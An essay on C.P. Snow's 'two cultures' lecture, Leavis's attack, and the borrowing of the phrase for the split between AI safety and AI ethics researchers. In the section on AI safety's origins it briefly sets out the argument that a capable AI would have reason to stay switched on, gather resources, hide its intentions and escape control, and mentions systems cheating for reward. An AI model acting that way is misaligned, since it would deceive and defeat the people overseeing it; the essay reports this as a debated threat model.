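# C.P. Snow's "two cultures" and the split between AI safety and AI ethics

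## What Snow argued in 1959

In a 1959 lecture at Cambridge, the English novelist C.P. Snow argued that scientists and literary intellectuals, whom he called "the two cultures", had almost stopped talking to each other. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) quote the lecture because their own field has splits that look similar. *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity* (Blackwell, 2025), a paper on AI and its ethics, refers to Snow by name. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a comparable divide, in which researchers who worry about catastrophe from very capable AI (AI safety) seldom write papers with researchers who study bias and other social harms (AI ethics).

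Snow (1905–1980) grew up in Leicester, where his father taught piano and clerked in a shoe factory, and went to Cambridge on a science scholarship (Mooney and Kirshenbaum, *The Culture Crosser*, 2009). During the Second World War he recruited physicists and other scientists for secret work on weapons and defences. He also did research in spectroscopy, held a fellowship at Christ's College from 1930, received a knighthood in 1957 and wrote several successful novels, among them *The Masters*, about the politics of a Cambridge college (Weissmann, *Introduction*, 2018). By his own account, Snow often spent the working day with scientists and the evening with writers.

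Snow (1956) first sketched the idea in *The Two Cultures*, a short article in the *New Statesman* of 6 October. He compared the mainly literary "traditional culture" to a state in rapid decline and called scientists "the new men". The article drew little response. On 7 May 1959 he returned to the subject in the Rede Lecture, an annual public lecture at Cambridge, titled "The Two Cultures and the Scientific Revolution". The magazine *Encounter* printed the text that June and July. Early reactions were mostly friendly, according to Jardine (2012) in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*; the uproar came with the critic F.R. Leavis's attack in 1962, and Snow revised his position the year after.

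### What Snow meant by a culture

Snow (1959), in *The Two Cultures*, used "culture" partly as an anthropologist would, for a group whose members share attitudes, standards, assumptions and patterns of behaviour. They need not understand one another's work. Biologists often have a hazy idea of contemporary physics, but Snow counted them in the same culture as physicists because he thought both responded alike without thinking about it, whatever their religion, politics or class. His examples were the conservative J.J. Thomson and the radical Einstein, the Christian Arthur Compton and the materialist J.D. Bernal, and the aristocrat Bertrand Russell and Ernest Rutherford, the son of an odd-job man.

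Snow's definition of a culture fits scientists better than literary intellectuals. He conceded that attitudes vary more at the literary pole, and he offered no matching list of writers who respond alike despite differing in everything else. In his account, literary intellectuals are united mainly by their "total incomprehension of science". He assumed that they are a culture in his own sense of the word.

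Snow often ran his claims together, but five of them can be true or false independently of one another. The quality of his evidence for these five varies widely.

### Claim 1: each side is ignorant of what the other knows

The largest body of evidence in the lecture concerns what scientists read. Snow estimated that Britain had about 50,000 working scientists and about 80,000 professional engineers and applied scientists. During and after the war, he and his colleagues interviewed between 30,000 and 40,000 of these 130,000 people, roughly a quarter, and learned something of their reading. A few had read everything that literary people discuss, but most had read almost no novels, poetry, plays or history. When pressed to name something they had read, they would admit to having tried a bit of Dickens, as though he were a very obscure author.

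A sample of that size would be strong evidence if Snow had reported it as a survey, but he gave no list of questions and no counts. Most of the men were under forty, and he had no comparable sample of anyone else. Lawyers or bank managers might have said the same about Dickens, in which case the interviews show only that busy people read little.

Snow's evidence for the ignorance of literary people came from social gatherings. Annoyed by guests who were laughing at the illiteracy of scientists, he asked "once or twice" how many of them could describe the Second Law of Thermodynamics. The guests could not, and they did not like the question. TIME, reporting the lecture, explained the law as the rule that heat always flows naturally from higher to lower temperatures. Snow regarded his question as roughly the scientific equivalent of asking whether someone had read a work of Shakespeare's. He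 guessed that no more than one in ten highly educated people could have coped with an easier question, such as what mass or acceleration means. Three years earlier, he had made the same comparison between great novels and the Second Law, but added that one ought not to press it too far.

In *'Two cultures' turns 50*, the philosopher Robert Crease defends Snow's anecdote about the Second Law. He grants that Snow's idea of culture is vague and his evidence anecdotal, but argues that the law is more than a piece of information because it expresses a basic structure of the world, and that Snow's question exposed a habit among literary people of treating their own culture as the whole of culture. On this reading, Snow was pointing out something his listeners could recognise for themselves rather than trying to prove it. That is a fair defence of a speech, but it doesn't establish how large the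 gap was.

Snow's other example was the recent discovery that parity is not conserved, which means that some processes in nature distinguish between left and right. Work by the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee had led to it about two years before the lecture. Snow argued that if the two cultures were in serious communication, the fellows at every High Table in Cambridge, where a college's scientists and non-scientists dine together, would have discussed it. He admitted that "I wasn't here" at the time, so he was only supposing that they had not.

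### Claim 2: the two sides dislike and misdescribe each other

Snow thought that ignorance had turned into hostility, especially among the young. Non-scientists saw scientists as brash and shallowly optimistic, while scientists saw literary people as short of foresight and unconcerned with their fellow men. He illustrated the difference in tone by contrasting T.S. Eliot, who hoped only to prepare the ground for a modern equivalent of a minor Elizabethan dramatist, with Rutherford, who proclaimed, rightly in Snow's view, that science was living through its own Elizabethan age.

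He also reported a conversation in which a distinguished scientist asked whether the influence of Yeats, Ezra Pound and Wyndham Lewis had not brought Auschwitz nearer. Snow thought that some early twentieth-century art was connected with vicious politics, but that scientists should not judge writers in general by those of 1914 to 1930. *Human Science or a Human Face?* (2004) treats this as agreement with the charge. If that reading is right, Snow was endorsing much of one of the hostile pictures he complained about.

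Snow thought relations between the two cultures were getting worse, partly because of money. A young scientist with a mediocre degree could expect a comfortable job, while a contemporary in English or history would be lucky to earn 60 percent as much. He cited no survey of what either group felt about the other.

### Claim 3: scientists are hopeful about social problems and literary intellectuals are not

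This claim depends on Snow's distinction between the individual and the social condition. Each person dies alone, and Snow believed that scientists felt this as deeply as anyone. But people can do something about hunger and early death, and he thought scientists tended to assume something was possible until proven otherwise. He argued that literary intellectuals were more likely to let their sense of private tragedy excuse them from trying. He wrote that scientists had "the future in their bones," while the traditional culture wished the future did not exist.

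Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites", after the English workers who smashed textile machinery in the 1810s, and said they had never tried to understand the industrial revolution. In his account, Ruskin, William Morris, Thoreau, Emerson and Lawrence had recoiled from it, and Ibsen, in old age, was the only world-class writer who seemed to understand it. When Snow asked guests at a literary party what a machine tool was, they looked shifty. He contrasted these intellectuals with his grandfather, a maintenance foreman in a tramway depot who had left school at ten and had no doubt that industrial life was less bad than what came before it.

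Famous writers who hated factories are easy to find, so a list of them cannot establish what literary people in general thought. Snow also weakened the contrast himself by saying that most pure scientists had been "devastatingly ignorant" of productive industry. The hopefulness also doesn't correspond closely to party politics. In the 1956 sketch, Snow found the Left strong only among physicists and biologists, and judged most engineers and chemists almost as conservative as doctors.

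### Claim 4: the traditional culture holds the power

In 1959 Snow asserted that the traditional culture still "manages the western world", and that the rise of science had hardly diminished its control. His 1956 article had compared that culture to a declining state, and he did not explain the change. He cited a few statesmen as evidence. Lord Salisbury had kept a private laboratory, Arthur Balfour had taken a more than amateur interest in science, and John Anderson had done chemical research in Leipzig before joining the Civil Service. Snow thought such careers had become unthinkable.

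The historian David Edgerton rejects Snow's whole account. In *Myths of decline* (1996), he reports that in the early 1970s 26 percent of Britain's most senior civil servants had a scientific, mathematical or technical education, against 14 percent in Germany and 10 percent in Italy. In the early 1950s scientists and technologists held about 20 percent of the seats on the boards of engineering firms, and accountants only about 10 percent. These figures seriously weaken the idea that Britain was unusually closed to scientists. They do less to weaken the claim that people without scientific training ran western countries, since even in Britain about three quarters of those top officials had none. But an official without a science degree was not necessarily a literary intellectual. Edgerton's sharper criticism is that Snow treated novelists as representative of the whole traditional culture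 and left out the lawyers, economists, philosophers and clergymen.

### Claim 5: broader education is the remedy

Snow thought the only way out was to rethink education. English schools made clever children specialise early, and schoolmasters blamed the scholarship examinations at Oxford and Cambridge. American schools taught nearly everyone up to eighteen, broadly but loosely. Soviet schools were also broad but far more demanding, and science and mathematics made up over 40 percent of the course. By his figures, Britain produced about 13,000 science and engineering graduates a year, the United States 65,000 and the Soviet Union 130,000. Per head of population, the United States produced roughly one and a half times as many as Britain, and the Soviet Union two and a half times as many. He wanted more professionals at every level, and politicians and a public who knew enough science to follow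 what scientists were talking about.

Snow described ignorance on both sides and thought scientists "self-impoverished" by their neglect of literature, but most of his detailed proposals concern the supply of scientists and engineers. Edgerton also disputes the shortage, saying that Britain in the 1950s and 1960s had more scientists and engineers per head than any other major capitalist country. Snow compared the yearly output of graduates and Edgerton the number of such people in the population, so both could be right, but Edgerton's figure makes it harder to blame Britain's troubles on a lack of scientists.

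Snow doubted that reform would come easily. He could think of only one case in English history where anyone had successfully resisted the drift to specialised mental exercises. Fifty years earlier, Cambridge had abolished the ranked order of merit in its mathematics examination.

### The rich and the poor

The last part of the lecture is about poor countries, which Snow called the main issue. Mooney and Kirshenbaum note that he later wished he had called the lecture "The Rich and the Poor". Snow argued that industrialisation was the only hope of the poor. It had brought food, health and literacy to ordinary people in the West, and the poor left the land for the factories wherever they had the choice. Russia had industrialised in about forty years and China seemed likely to need little more than half that time, so he thought India, Africa, South-east Asia, Latin America and the Middle East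 could do it within fifty. They would need capital from abroad, teachers, and engineers willing to give ten years of their lives. For India alone, he estimated 10,000 to 20,000 engineers from Britain and the United States. He expected the Communist countries to help if the West did not.

The first half of the lecture supports this argument. Snow argued that a governing class that understood neither science nor industry could not grasp how fast such a change could happen, and so would not pay for it.

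Snow was sure that the gap between rich and poor countries would be gone by the year 2000, but it persisted. Crease calls the expectation naive. In Edge's *Our Two Cultures* (2009), the science journalist Peter Dizikes ties it to the Cold War and to the 1950s theory that every country could follow the same path of development. He also finds a tension in Snow's argument, which described an industrial revolution that advanced while intellectuals failed to notice, yet blamed the indifference of poets and novelists for holding up progress in Snow's own day. Costa (2024), in *The West German and Italian Left in the "Two Cultures" Debate*, likewise connects Snow to the period's faith in growth and expert management, and cites the historian Guy Ortolano, who called Snow's politics "technocratic liberalism", meaning prosperity through technology under an elite chosen for talent. The failed forecast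 counts against Snow's certainty that the gap would close, whether through Western goodwill and foresight or perhaps amid war and starvation, but it has little bearing on whether scientists and writers understood each other.

### Why only two

Before the lecture, some of Snow's friends, including the historians J.H. Plumb and Alan Bullock and several American sociologists, had told him that there must be at least three cultures. They were not scientists, but they shared much of the scientists' outlook and refused to be grouped with literary people whose hopelessness about society they disliked. Snow respected the argument and told his audience that "the number 2 is a very dangerous number" and that any attempt to divide things in two deserved suspicion.

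Snow admitted that there was also a wide gap within the scientific culture, where pure scientists and engineers often completely misunderstood each other. As a young researcher at Cambridge, he had looked down on applied work and taken pride in science that could have no practical use. Blackwell, who worked as an AI engineer before becoming an academic, thinks Snow still treated science and engineering as one on an important point, by assuming that respect for laboratory science would deliver the benefits of engineering. Turning a laboratory result into a working product takes quite different skills from producing the result.

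Snow kept the two cultures anyway. He had considered finer divisions for a long time but decided they would do more harm than good. He wanted something between "a dashing metaphor" and "a cultural map", and he thought two cultures were about right for that.

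## Leavis's attack and Snow's revision, 1962 to 1964

F.R. Leavis (1895–1978), a literary critic at Downing College, Cambridge, had argued for thirty years that English should be the central subject of a university. On 28 February 1962 he used the college's annual Richmond Lecture to attack Snow. According to *Prospect*'s *Two cultures at forty*, Leavis kept reporters out, disliked the garbled accounts that followed, and published the text in the *Spectator* to correct them. Jardine recounts that lawyers had warned the magazine of "serious professional libels", so an assistant editor took the text to Snow's home, and Snow agreed to let it appear. It ran on 9 March. Collini (2013) records in *A note on the text* that a book version followed in October, with an added essay on Snow's lecture by the biochemist Michael Yudkin.

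The novelist Howard Jacobson, then a student of Leavis's, remembered senior Cambridge figures gathering their robes and walking out one by one while the students counted them. *Revisiting the Two Cultures Debate Sixty Years On* (Brown, 2026) prints his account. Leavis said he had ignored Snow until he found applicants to Cambridge repeating Snow's ideas in their entrance essays. Jardine suspects that a 1960 review mocking Leavis's short list of great English novelists, written by Snow, also annoyed Leavis, though the historian Guy Ortolano doubts that Leavis ever saw it.

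### The abuse

Leavis called Snow "intellectually as undistinguished as it is possible to be" and said he did not exist as a novelist. Leavis also claimed to remember hearing, or perhaps dreaming, that "an electronic brain called Charlie" wrote Snow's novels from chapter headings.

Some of Leavis's personal attack was relevant if Snow's authority depended on his mastery of both cultures. Snow had presented himself as at home in both, and Leavis (1962), in *Two Cultures?*, set out to show that he was at home in neither. But even if Snow's novels were as bad as Leavis thought, most scientists still had not read Dickens. The physicist J.D. Bernal defended Snow's reputation as a scientist in a letter to the *Spectator*. He had worked with Snow at Cambridge in 1932 and remembered him as a brilliant physical chemist.

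The response focused mainly on Leavis's insults. Kimball's *"The two cultures" today* (1994), which strongly favours Leavis, reports that the *Spectator* printed more than thirty angry letters, most of them firmly on Snow's side. Brown points out, though, that news of a polite lecture might never have left the college.

### One culture or two

Leavis argued that there was only one culture. Like the Victorian critic Matthew Arnold, he used the word to mean the best that people have thought and said, and in that sense scientists have no separate culture. Snow had mostly meant shared habits and attitudes. Because Leavis used the word differently, his argument does not rebut Snow's. Scientists may well share habits that do not amount to a culture in Arnold's sense, so both men could be right.

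Leavis's deeper reason for saying it was that people had to create a human world together, including language, before anyone could do science. The literary scholar Patricia Waugh (2009), reviewing Ortolano's book on the controversy, takes him to mean that people live by an understanding they can't fully put into rules, that literature expresses this understanding best, and that science grows out of it. Even if that is true, it shows only that physicists and critics share a foundation, and they might still find each other's work incomprehensible.

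Leavis came closer to answering Snow's comparison of the Second Law of Thermodynamics with a work of Shakespeare's when he replied that "equations between orders so disparate are meaningless". The philosopher Stephen Toulmin (1962) disagreed, and thought it both meaningful and true to say that ignorance of what Galileo and Darwin did for human understanding is as grave a defect as ignorance of D.H. Lawrence and Joseph Conrad. Toulmin defended Snow's comparison by changing what people were expected to know. He wanted them to know why an idea mattered, which they could learn from a history book, whereas Snow had asked his fellow party guests to describe the Second Law. Leavis's objection weakens Snow's test, but not the view that educated people should know some science.

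### Whom Snow was describing

Leavis also complained that Snow moved without warning between a few writers and "literary intellectuals" in general. Most critics and teachers of literature are not poets, and we can learn little about their politics from Ezra Pound's. Kimball adds that Snow then moved from literary intellectuals to the whole "traditional culture", which on any ordinary reading would include Galileo, Newton and Kant. The objection has force because Snow needed the small group to represent the large one, both when he argued that literary people lacked hope for society and when he argued that their culture ran the West.

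Leavis thought the literary people Snow had met were London reviewers and journalists, and academics who increasingly resembled them. In his view these people were ignorant of literature too. If he was right, Snow's party guests were a poor sample of serious readers, but Leavis gave no reason to think that serious readers knew any more science or could have talked to a physicist. Toulmin considered Leavis himself an extreme member of the literary group, whether or not he cared to talk to the others.

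Snow had said that literary intellectuals never tried to understand the industrial revolution. Leavis answered that Dickens, Ruskin and Lawrence had written profoundly about what it did to people. That is a good reply to the charge that writers didn't understand the change, but a weaker reply to the charge that they were hostile to it, since a writer can record a change carefully and still hate it. Brown thinks Snow was more right about literary anxiety over science and technology than Leavis allowed.

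The two men also disagreed about Snow's statement that the poor had left the land for the factories wherever they had the chance. Leavis treated it as callous. A historian, probably Snow's friend J.H. Plumb, replied in *The Spectator* (1962) that it was a simple historical fact. It may well be, but Leavis cared about what people lost by moving, and we can't learn that from the fact that they moved.

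### What rising living standards leave out

Snow had separated the individual condition from the social one, and he called the prospect of material improvement "jam". Leavis asked where social hope could be found if not in individuals. He insisted that individual lives "cannot be aggregated", a phrase that *Prospect*'s *Two Cultures?* calls still persuasive. He said that great literature makes readers ask "What for – what ultimately for?", and he thought Snow had never asked this. He also asked who would claim that the average member of a modern society was more fully human, or more alive, than a Bushman or an Indian peasant. The artist Michael Ayrton replied in *The Spectator* (1962) that he would claim it, because the Bushman spent his life desperately trying to stay alive.

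Leavis thought prosperity was not enough, but he was not asking anyone to give up technology. Kimball stresses that he accepted the importance of hygiene and living standards, and did not object to better scientific education. Leavis expected science to change human life so fast that people would need all their powers of judgement to cope, which is why he wanted English at the centre of the university. Snow could have accepted that prosperity is not enough and still put food first, since hungry people are individuals too.

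In *London Letter*, a report for the American magazine *Partisan Review*, the philosopher Richard Wollheim (1962) found the attack on jam evasive because it left unclear whether Leavis thought that rising living standards threatened culture or only that preoccupation with them did. Wollheim argued that Leavis needed historical evidence for the first view and, for the second, an explanation of why living standards would keep rising once people cared less about them. Wollheim conceded that Leavis had disowned both views in the lecture, but believed that he relied on them anyway.

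This is the argument of Leavis's that moves furthest from Snow's opening complaint that scientists and writers don't understand each other, because it concerns what a society should aim at. But Snow had raised that question himself when he ended his lecture with a plan to industrialise the poor countries, so Leavis was entitled to pursue it.

### The replies

Toulmin and Bernal thought that Leavis had proved Snow right. Toulmin wrote that only in the Dark Ages could an academic critic have dismissed the study of nature as irrelevant to the central problems of life and kept a serious following. Bernal called Leavis's lecture an almost unsurpassable caricature of the literary culture. But one rude critic is weak evidence about literary people in general, and people did not take sides strictly by field. The poet Gavin Ewart (1962), whom Leavis had taught in the 1930s, wrote that Snow was right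 and there were two cultures. Yudkin, the biochemist, told readers that Snow did not speak for all scientists.

The *Spectator* was more careful in a leading article on 30 March. It accepted Snow's plea for more scientific education and a broader school curriculum, and noted that Leavis had not disputed it. It rejected Snow's idea that members of a culture respond alike without thinking, which it called crippling and potentially tyrannical among civilised people. It found the word "philosophy" missing from his lecture, by which it meant an effort to give moral direction. It argued that scientific knowledge gives people power but no guidance on how to use it. Its example was the scientists who built the V2 rocket for the Nazis and went on to comfortable positions in America or the Soviet Union. Brown similarly argues that Snow partly blamed writers for Auschwitz but overlooked the chemists,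 engineers and doctors whose work it required. Both examples count heavily against Snow's belief that science has a moral component "right in the grain" of it.

The American critic Lionel Trilling, writing in *Commentary* in June 1962, called Leavis's tone "a bad tone, an impermissible tone". Collini's introduction to the 2013 edition describes this as a very widely held view. But Trilling agreed with much of what Leavis said. Combrink's *C.P. Snow — The Two Cultures* (1981) quotes Trilling's judgement that Snow had indicted literature on social and moral grounds, as a danger to the nation's well-being. Trilling also noticed that in Snow's account the two cultures are divided more by their attitudes to the future than by ignorance of each other's work. This is probably the most useful observation anyone made in the 1962 debate, because it separates Snow's complaint about ignorance from his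 complaint about values.

Wollheim was harsher on both men. He described Leavis's lecture as in most respects a mirror image of Snow's, with the same confusions but with praise and blame reversed. Snow had failed to distinguish science from technology, for instance, and Toulmin noted that Leavis blurred science, technology and material comfort. Wollheim also thought that Snow had not explained why an education without science was incomplete, or settled whether the divide threatened civilisation, material progress or the West's position in the Cold War.

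### Snow's second look

Snow waited until October 1963 to reply, in the *Times Literary Supplement*. Cambridge University Press published the essay with the original lecture in 1964 as *The Two Cultures: A Second Look*. He said little about Leavis, remarking only that a very few of his critics had been abusive to an abnormal extent. He also said his ideas were not original. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski and others had written about the same problems in the 1950s without attracting much response, and Snow thought the time had been right by 1959.

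In his largest concession, Snow now agreed that a third culture was emerging, though in 1959 he had kept the number at two against his friends' advice. The new culture was made up of people in social history, sociology, demography, political science, economics, psychology, medicine and architecture. They shared an interest in the facts of how human beings live or have lived. Snow hoped they would stand between the other two groups and make communication easier.

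He also retreated from his claim that the traditional culture managed the western world. He denied having meant that literary intellectuals made the main decisions. He wrote that they expressed and partly shaped the mood of non-scientists, and that although they didn't make the decisions, "their words seep into the minds of those who do". This claim is more plausible than the original but much harder to test. Figures on how many senior officials had scientific training, such as Edgerton's, no longer bear on it directly, and Snow gave no way to measure how much novelists influence ministers.

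Snow largely kept the rest. He restated his view that the cultures were divided, and developed the hope that scientists on both sides of the Cold War could help end it by working together. He answered the charge that he ignored politics by saying that he had written more about it than most people, especially about how small groups really reach decisions. Combrink finds this unconvincing because Snow's expertise was in Westminster, while his plan for the poor countries depended on international politics.

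The third culture corrects Snow's classification but does not answer Leavis. He wanted to know what a longer life was for, whereas a sociologist can find out whether factory workers live longer than farm labourers, and perhaps whether they are happier.

### What the quarrel was about

Stefan Collini, who edited modern editions of both lectures, relates the quarrel to its period. In Waugh's summary of his 1993 introduction to Snow, Britain around 1960 combined gloom about economic decline and the loss of empire with the ambitions of a younger generation that had benefited from wider access to education. Temperament also mattered. Collini joked that a malevolent deity who wanted to embody Leavis's deepest dislikes in one man could not have done better than Snow. In his 2013 introduction, he asks whether Leavis's lecture deserves to be a minor classic, as a critic's attack on attitudes, including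 the goal of economic growth, that were so common that most people took them for self-evident truths.

Ortolano goes further in *The Two Cultures Controversy* (2009). He asks why the argument became so ferocious in the early 1960s, given that people had argued about the arts and sciences for generations and Snow and Leavis had lived peacefully in and around Cambridge for more than thirty years. He answers that the two men were fighting over Britain's past, present and future. Both were liberals who believed in advancement by merit. Snow expected experts, technology and growth to improve life, while Leavis, whom Ortolano calls a radical liberal, thought industrial society had damaged something that growth could not replace. Ortolano therefore wants historians to stop using "two cultures" to analyse other disputes, because they would be applying the categories of one unusual moment to very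 different circumstances. If he is right, anyone who borrows the phrase for AI should be careful.

Waugh objects that Collini had already made much of this case, and that Ortolano is wrong to treat the disciplines as almost a smokescreen. She says Ortolano barely analyses the language of either lecture, although Leavis's politics grew out of his belief that literature is a form of knowledge. She is persuasive about Leavis, but Ortolano's reading better fits Yudkin and Ewart, who each took the side opposite to the one their training would suggest. It also better fits the fact that Leavis never opposed the better scientific education Snow was asking for.

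That last fact matters most for later uses of Snow's phrase. Snow blamed the divide on ignorance and prescribed schooling, and Toulmin and Bernal took Leavis's hostility as another symptom of the divide. But a critic who could recite the Second Law and a physicist who had read all of Lawrence might disagree about whether a country should put economic growth first. Better communication would have let Snow and Leavis state that disagreement more clearly, and perhaps more politely, but would not have resolved it, because it was about ends.

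## AI safety, AI ethics and the borrowing of Snow's phrase

Snow and Leavis disagreed about what a society should aim at, whereas AI safety and AI ethics researchers share at least a broad aim. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) describes that aim as ensuring that AI benefits society. But the two groups worry about different harms and came to the subject by different routes.

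### Where AI safety came from

AI safety grew out of an argument about machines more intelligent than people. Roytburg traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Häggström's version, the argument has three premises: people can build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to control the world, they may do so fairly soon, and unless people take great care, the machine's goals may conflict with human welfare.

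The last premise needs the most defence and rests on two further ideas. One is that almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine might have making paperclips as its only goal. The other is that almost any goal gives a machine reason to stay switched on, gather resources and hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. Häggström grants that nobody has proved this as a theorem, but thinks it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

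Bostrom concluded that people should work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals they intend, before superintelligent machines exist. Yudkowsky went further and argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good, made existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) a moral priority and strongly influenced the field.

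Some scientists who knew these arguments kept their distance. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Scott Aaronson recalled following the discussion from about 2006. As a quantum computing theorist, he thought a science needed either experiments or rigorous mathematics, and he saw neither. He thought researchers could not discover their mistakes without one or the other, and he feared they would work on whatever their leaders considered important.

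*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by machine-learning researchers, turned worries about AI into five technical problems: preventing harmful side effects, stopping a system from earning its reward by cheating, supervising work that people cannot easily check, letting a system explore safely, and keeping it reliable in situations unlike its training. Language models such as GPT-3 then gave researchers something to experiment on. Aaronson thought this had made recognisable progress possible, and in 2022 he took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI.

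### Where AI ethics came from

AI ethics began with systems already in use. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace it to algorithmic bias research, machine ethics, critical theory (the study of power and domination in society) and science and technology studies (the study of how societies and their technologies shape each other). *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to adopt AI.

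FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, is a main venue for AI ethics, and its name lists the field's central concerns. Fairness researchers look for bias in data and models. Those who study accountability ask which people and institutions should answer for the harm a system does, and those who study transparency try to make automated decisions understandable to the people affected.

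The two communities can describe the same failure differently. Suppose a program ranks women low for a job because it learned from a firm's past hiring. Roytburg's account suggests that a safety researcher would tend to say the developers had given the program the wrong objective. An ethics researcher would tend to say the program was repeating the firm's past discrimination, and would ask whose interests the objective served. A better objective might satisfy the safety researcher, but the ethics researcher might conclude the firm should not automate the decision at all.

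### Two factions

In August 2022, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the dispute in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, published on the news site Vox. She called the safety side "AI alignment" and said the two sides often worked on similar problems. The Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022) reprints her remark that the two camps "sometimes stridently dislike each other".

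Piper thought the fight was unnecessary. She pointed out that climate researchers who study present warming do not usually condemn colleagues who study its long-term effects. The comparison is imperfect because climate researchers broadly agree that long-term warming is real, whereas Bristow and colleagues report that people in AI ethics tend to think uncontrollable AI is very improbable, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. People who hold that view have reason to object when others spend money on the risk.

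In his November 2022 lecture, Aaronson said he had been surprised to learn that AI ethics and AI alignment were "two communities that despise each other", and compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, the rival groups in a Monty Python film. He thought politics played a part, since AI ethics people were almost all on the left and alignment people were often centrists or libertarians. Aaronson was new to the field, having worked on AI safety for only five months, and he warned that he was simplifying radically.

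Häggström, who says his own work is mostly on the safety side, expected to find equal hostility in both directions. Instead he found that calls for the other side to give up public attention came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He may be right about that, but such calls are only part of how the two groups treated each other. Bristow and colleagues record that safety people dismissed ethics researchers' concerns as "pet issues" or as quarrels about status, and that some people who raised such concerns suffered professionally, often at the hands of technology companies.

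### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 30,000, asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs, or "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

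The first work in the letter's notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 FAccT paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, rejected the letter in a reply published on 31 March, the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

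The four agreed with some of the letter. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them endorsing watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such recommendations. They also objected to the letter's source, the Future of Life Institute, which they called a "longtermist organization" in a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced. Longtermists hold that people in the far future matter as much as people alive now, and the four associated the institute with hopes of colonising space and creating trillions of digital people. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

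The letter gave some attention to present harms. Besides watermarking, it called for independent audits, new regulators and legal liability for harm caused by AI. But the critics were right about its emphasis. Its main demand applied only to systems more powerful than any yet released, and a pause in training them would not help a woman just refused credit by an existing program.

A dispute about resources lay behind this exchange. Bristow and colleagues report that people in AI ethics believe talk of extinction diverts money and attention from present harms. They also say this talk helps technology companies, because it makes their products seem powerful and distracts regulators from issues such as copyright and surveillance.

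Häggström cites two preliminary studies on diverted attention. Grunewald (2023) tracked several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after the spring of 2023 and found a substantial net increase. In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), people who were first exposed to AI safety concerns were more supportive of tackling AI ethics problems. Neither result is conclusive, and the release of GPT-4 that same spring could explain much of the increase Grunewald found. Still, they count against the simple view that when one field gains attention, the other must lose as much. The studies do not address whether companies profit from talk of extinction.

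### Bender's objection to "schism"

Journalists and researchers, including Roytburg, have called the divide a schism. Bender rejected the word in a July 2023 post titled *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. She objects that a schism is a split in a body that was once whole, and AI safety and AI ethics never formed one community. Bristow and colleagues cite the post for her remark that AI will probably not hurt elites until it has hurt everybody else. They also cite it as an example of critics finding nothing of value in the safety side's concerns.

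The history mostly supports her view of the word. The study of biased algorithms and Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence began in different disciplines, and Bristow and colleagues say that in many cases the communities have never had substantive contact. *Studying People to Study AI* identifies some shared origins of the two fields, including safety engineering and the ethics of technology, but two groups can draw on the same earlier work without ever having worked together.

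Snow said that scientists and literary intellectuals had almost *ceased* to communicate, and he remembered statesmen who had kept laboratories. If Bender is right that AI safety and AI ethics were never united, they have no such earlier harmony to restore. They could still cooperate, but anyone who wants them to has to say what both groups would gain from it now.

### Puzzle solvers and social stewards

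Piper, Aaronson and Häggström describe the split between AI safety and AI ethics in their own terms. The clearest borrowing from Snow concerns a different split, within data science. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022) cite Snow's lecture in *Atomist or Holist?*, a preprint that the journal *Patterns* later published, and suggest that a similar dynamic may be dividing data scientists, a term they use to include AI researchers and engineers.

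In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to add a section on the broader impact of their work, and ethics experts reviewed papers that the technical reviewers had flagged. Other conferences and journals followed. Some researchers welcomed the change, while others thought it threatened academic freedom, and the argument sometimes included name-calling and threats of "cancellation".

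Greene and colleagues explain the conflict with two types, the atomist and the holist. Atomists think of themselves as puzzle solvers, an image that comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. He argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of standards that determines which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution. In AI, the standards include well-known test datasets and measures of accuracy. A puzzle solver tries to get better results by those standards and thinks other people should decide what to do with them.

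Holists see themselves as social stewards. They compare their position to that of a doctor or trustee, who knows more than the person depending on them and must therefore act in that person's interest. Because data scientists understand AI's capabilities better than most citizens and politicians do, holists think they should warn the public and sometimes refuse a job. Greene and colleagues mention one group of researchers who declined to build an algorithm because they thought it would reinforce injustice in the prison system.

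Atomists and holists also disagree about facts and values. Atomists agree with the sociologist Max Weber, who argued in 1917 that science can find the best means to a given end but cannot determine which ends people should choose. On this view, it is unclear what an ethics reviewer is an expert in. Nearly all data scientists accept that a model cannot minimise both bias and variance, two standard kinds of error, at the same time, but they are much less likely to agree on whether a model's accuracy matters more than people's ability to understand it. Holists reply that values already shape research, for instance when someone decides what "fair" will mean in a program, and that it is better to discuss them openly.

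Greene and colleagues say that most philosophers now doubt that facts and values separate cleanly. This doubt helps the holists less than it may seem to, because conference reviewers may be poor judges of values even if every technical choice involves them.

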